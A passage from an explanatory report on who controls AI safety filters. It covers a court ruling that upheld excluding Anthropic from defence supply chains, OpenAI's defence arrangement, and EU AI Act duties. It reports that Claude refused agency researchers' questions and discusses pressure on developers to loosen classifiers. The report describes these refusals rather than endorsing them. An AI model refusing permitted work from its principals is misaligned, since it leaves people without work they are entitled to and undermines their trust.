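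Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence behind the designation. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had called a possible military operation a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the court still took them into account.

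According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model once the department had it, so the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic could interfere later. A refusal trained into a model can therefore count as a supply chain risk.

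By that reasoning, OpenAI's safeguards could look riskier than Anthropic's. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, whereas OpenAI openly keeps the power to update classifiers on a deployed system. The department agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, and the court let the secretary judge which suppliers are a risk. But a developer that knows what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to loosen a classifier when the department complains, even if the contract gives the developer the final decision.

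The ruling has drawn criticism from outside the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which advises government contractors, asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk too. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. A Trump-aligned think tank sided with the department.

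Anthropic asked for that rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18. As of November 20, the full court hadn't decided whether to grant it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to take the case because it had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

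The exclusion can apply to guards as well as chatbots. Contractors may have to report direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's products in their work for the government, and stop using them if the department tells them to. A contractor that used Claude only to judge another model's replies would presumably have to switch to a different guard.

### The EU: separate duties and no compulsory filter

Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that puts a chatbot into service under its own name is normally both its provider and its "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

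| Who has the duty | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2, 2025 |
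| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, make the system accurate and robust | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations to train it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

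The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to these dates. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. A chatbot that explains fees isn't high-risk, but if the bank had it score loan applicants, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model's developer never intended that use.

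A filter can help meet several of these duties, though none explicitly requires one. A developer could use classifiers to reduce systemic risks, and a bank could use a guard to make a high-risk system more robust.

Neither the model developer nor the deployer can meet its legal duty just by pointing to the other's filter. Anthropic would still have to do its work on systemic risk even if banks run Bedrock Guardrails. A bank with a high-risk system could count the developer's classifiers among its protections, but it would still have to show that the whole system met the requirements. Those classifiers might not help much, because they mostly screen for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not unfair lending decisions.

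For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply its components. The supplier has to give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. A bank could therefore get more detail about a commercial guard than the vendor normally publishes. The rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so it probably wouldn't cover NVIDIA's toolkit, but the bank can already read that toolkit's code.

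Ansari cites the researcher Kontosis, who criticizes the Act for putting duties on developers but leaving it largely unresolved who answers for harm once a model is in use. The Act wouldn't stop a bank from running a chatbot without a guard if the chatbot is outside the high-risk list, though financial regulators might.

### Who can overrule whom

| | Chinese public service | OpenAI's defence agreement | EU AI Act |
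|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the filter's policy | The state, with some room for the company to add rules | OpenAI, alongside the uses agreed in the contract | Whoever runs the filter |
| Who has to run it | The company that offers the service | OpenAI, by its own account | Nobody by name |
| Who can loosen it | The company, down to the state's minimum | OpenAI | Whoever runs it, if it still meets its duties |
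| Who can put pressure on that company | The authorities that handle filing | The department, as a customer and through its power to exclude suppliers | The Commission for models, mostly national authorities for systems |

A Chinese deployer can block answers that the developer's model would give, so its filter is separate from the developer, but it is far less independent of the state. If the authorities forbid another subject, the deployer has to block it, even if its customers or the developer disagree.

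OpenAI's contract has the opposite arrangement, in which the developer can refuse its customer. But that customer is part of a government that can exclude a supplier from defence work, so the right to refuse may protect OpenAI less than it would against a bank.

Under the AI Act, a bank and a developer generally can't switch off each other's filters unless a contract allows it. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market, and national authorities can do much the same to the provider of a system. They could order a company to fix a filter too weak to meet the company's duties, but for most chatbots the Act sets no standard for how many harmful requests a filter may miss or how many harmless ones it may refuse.
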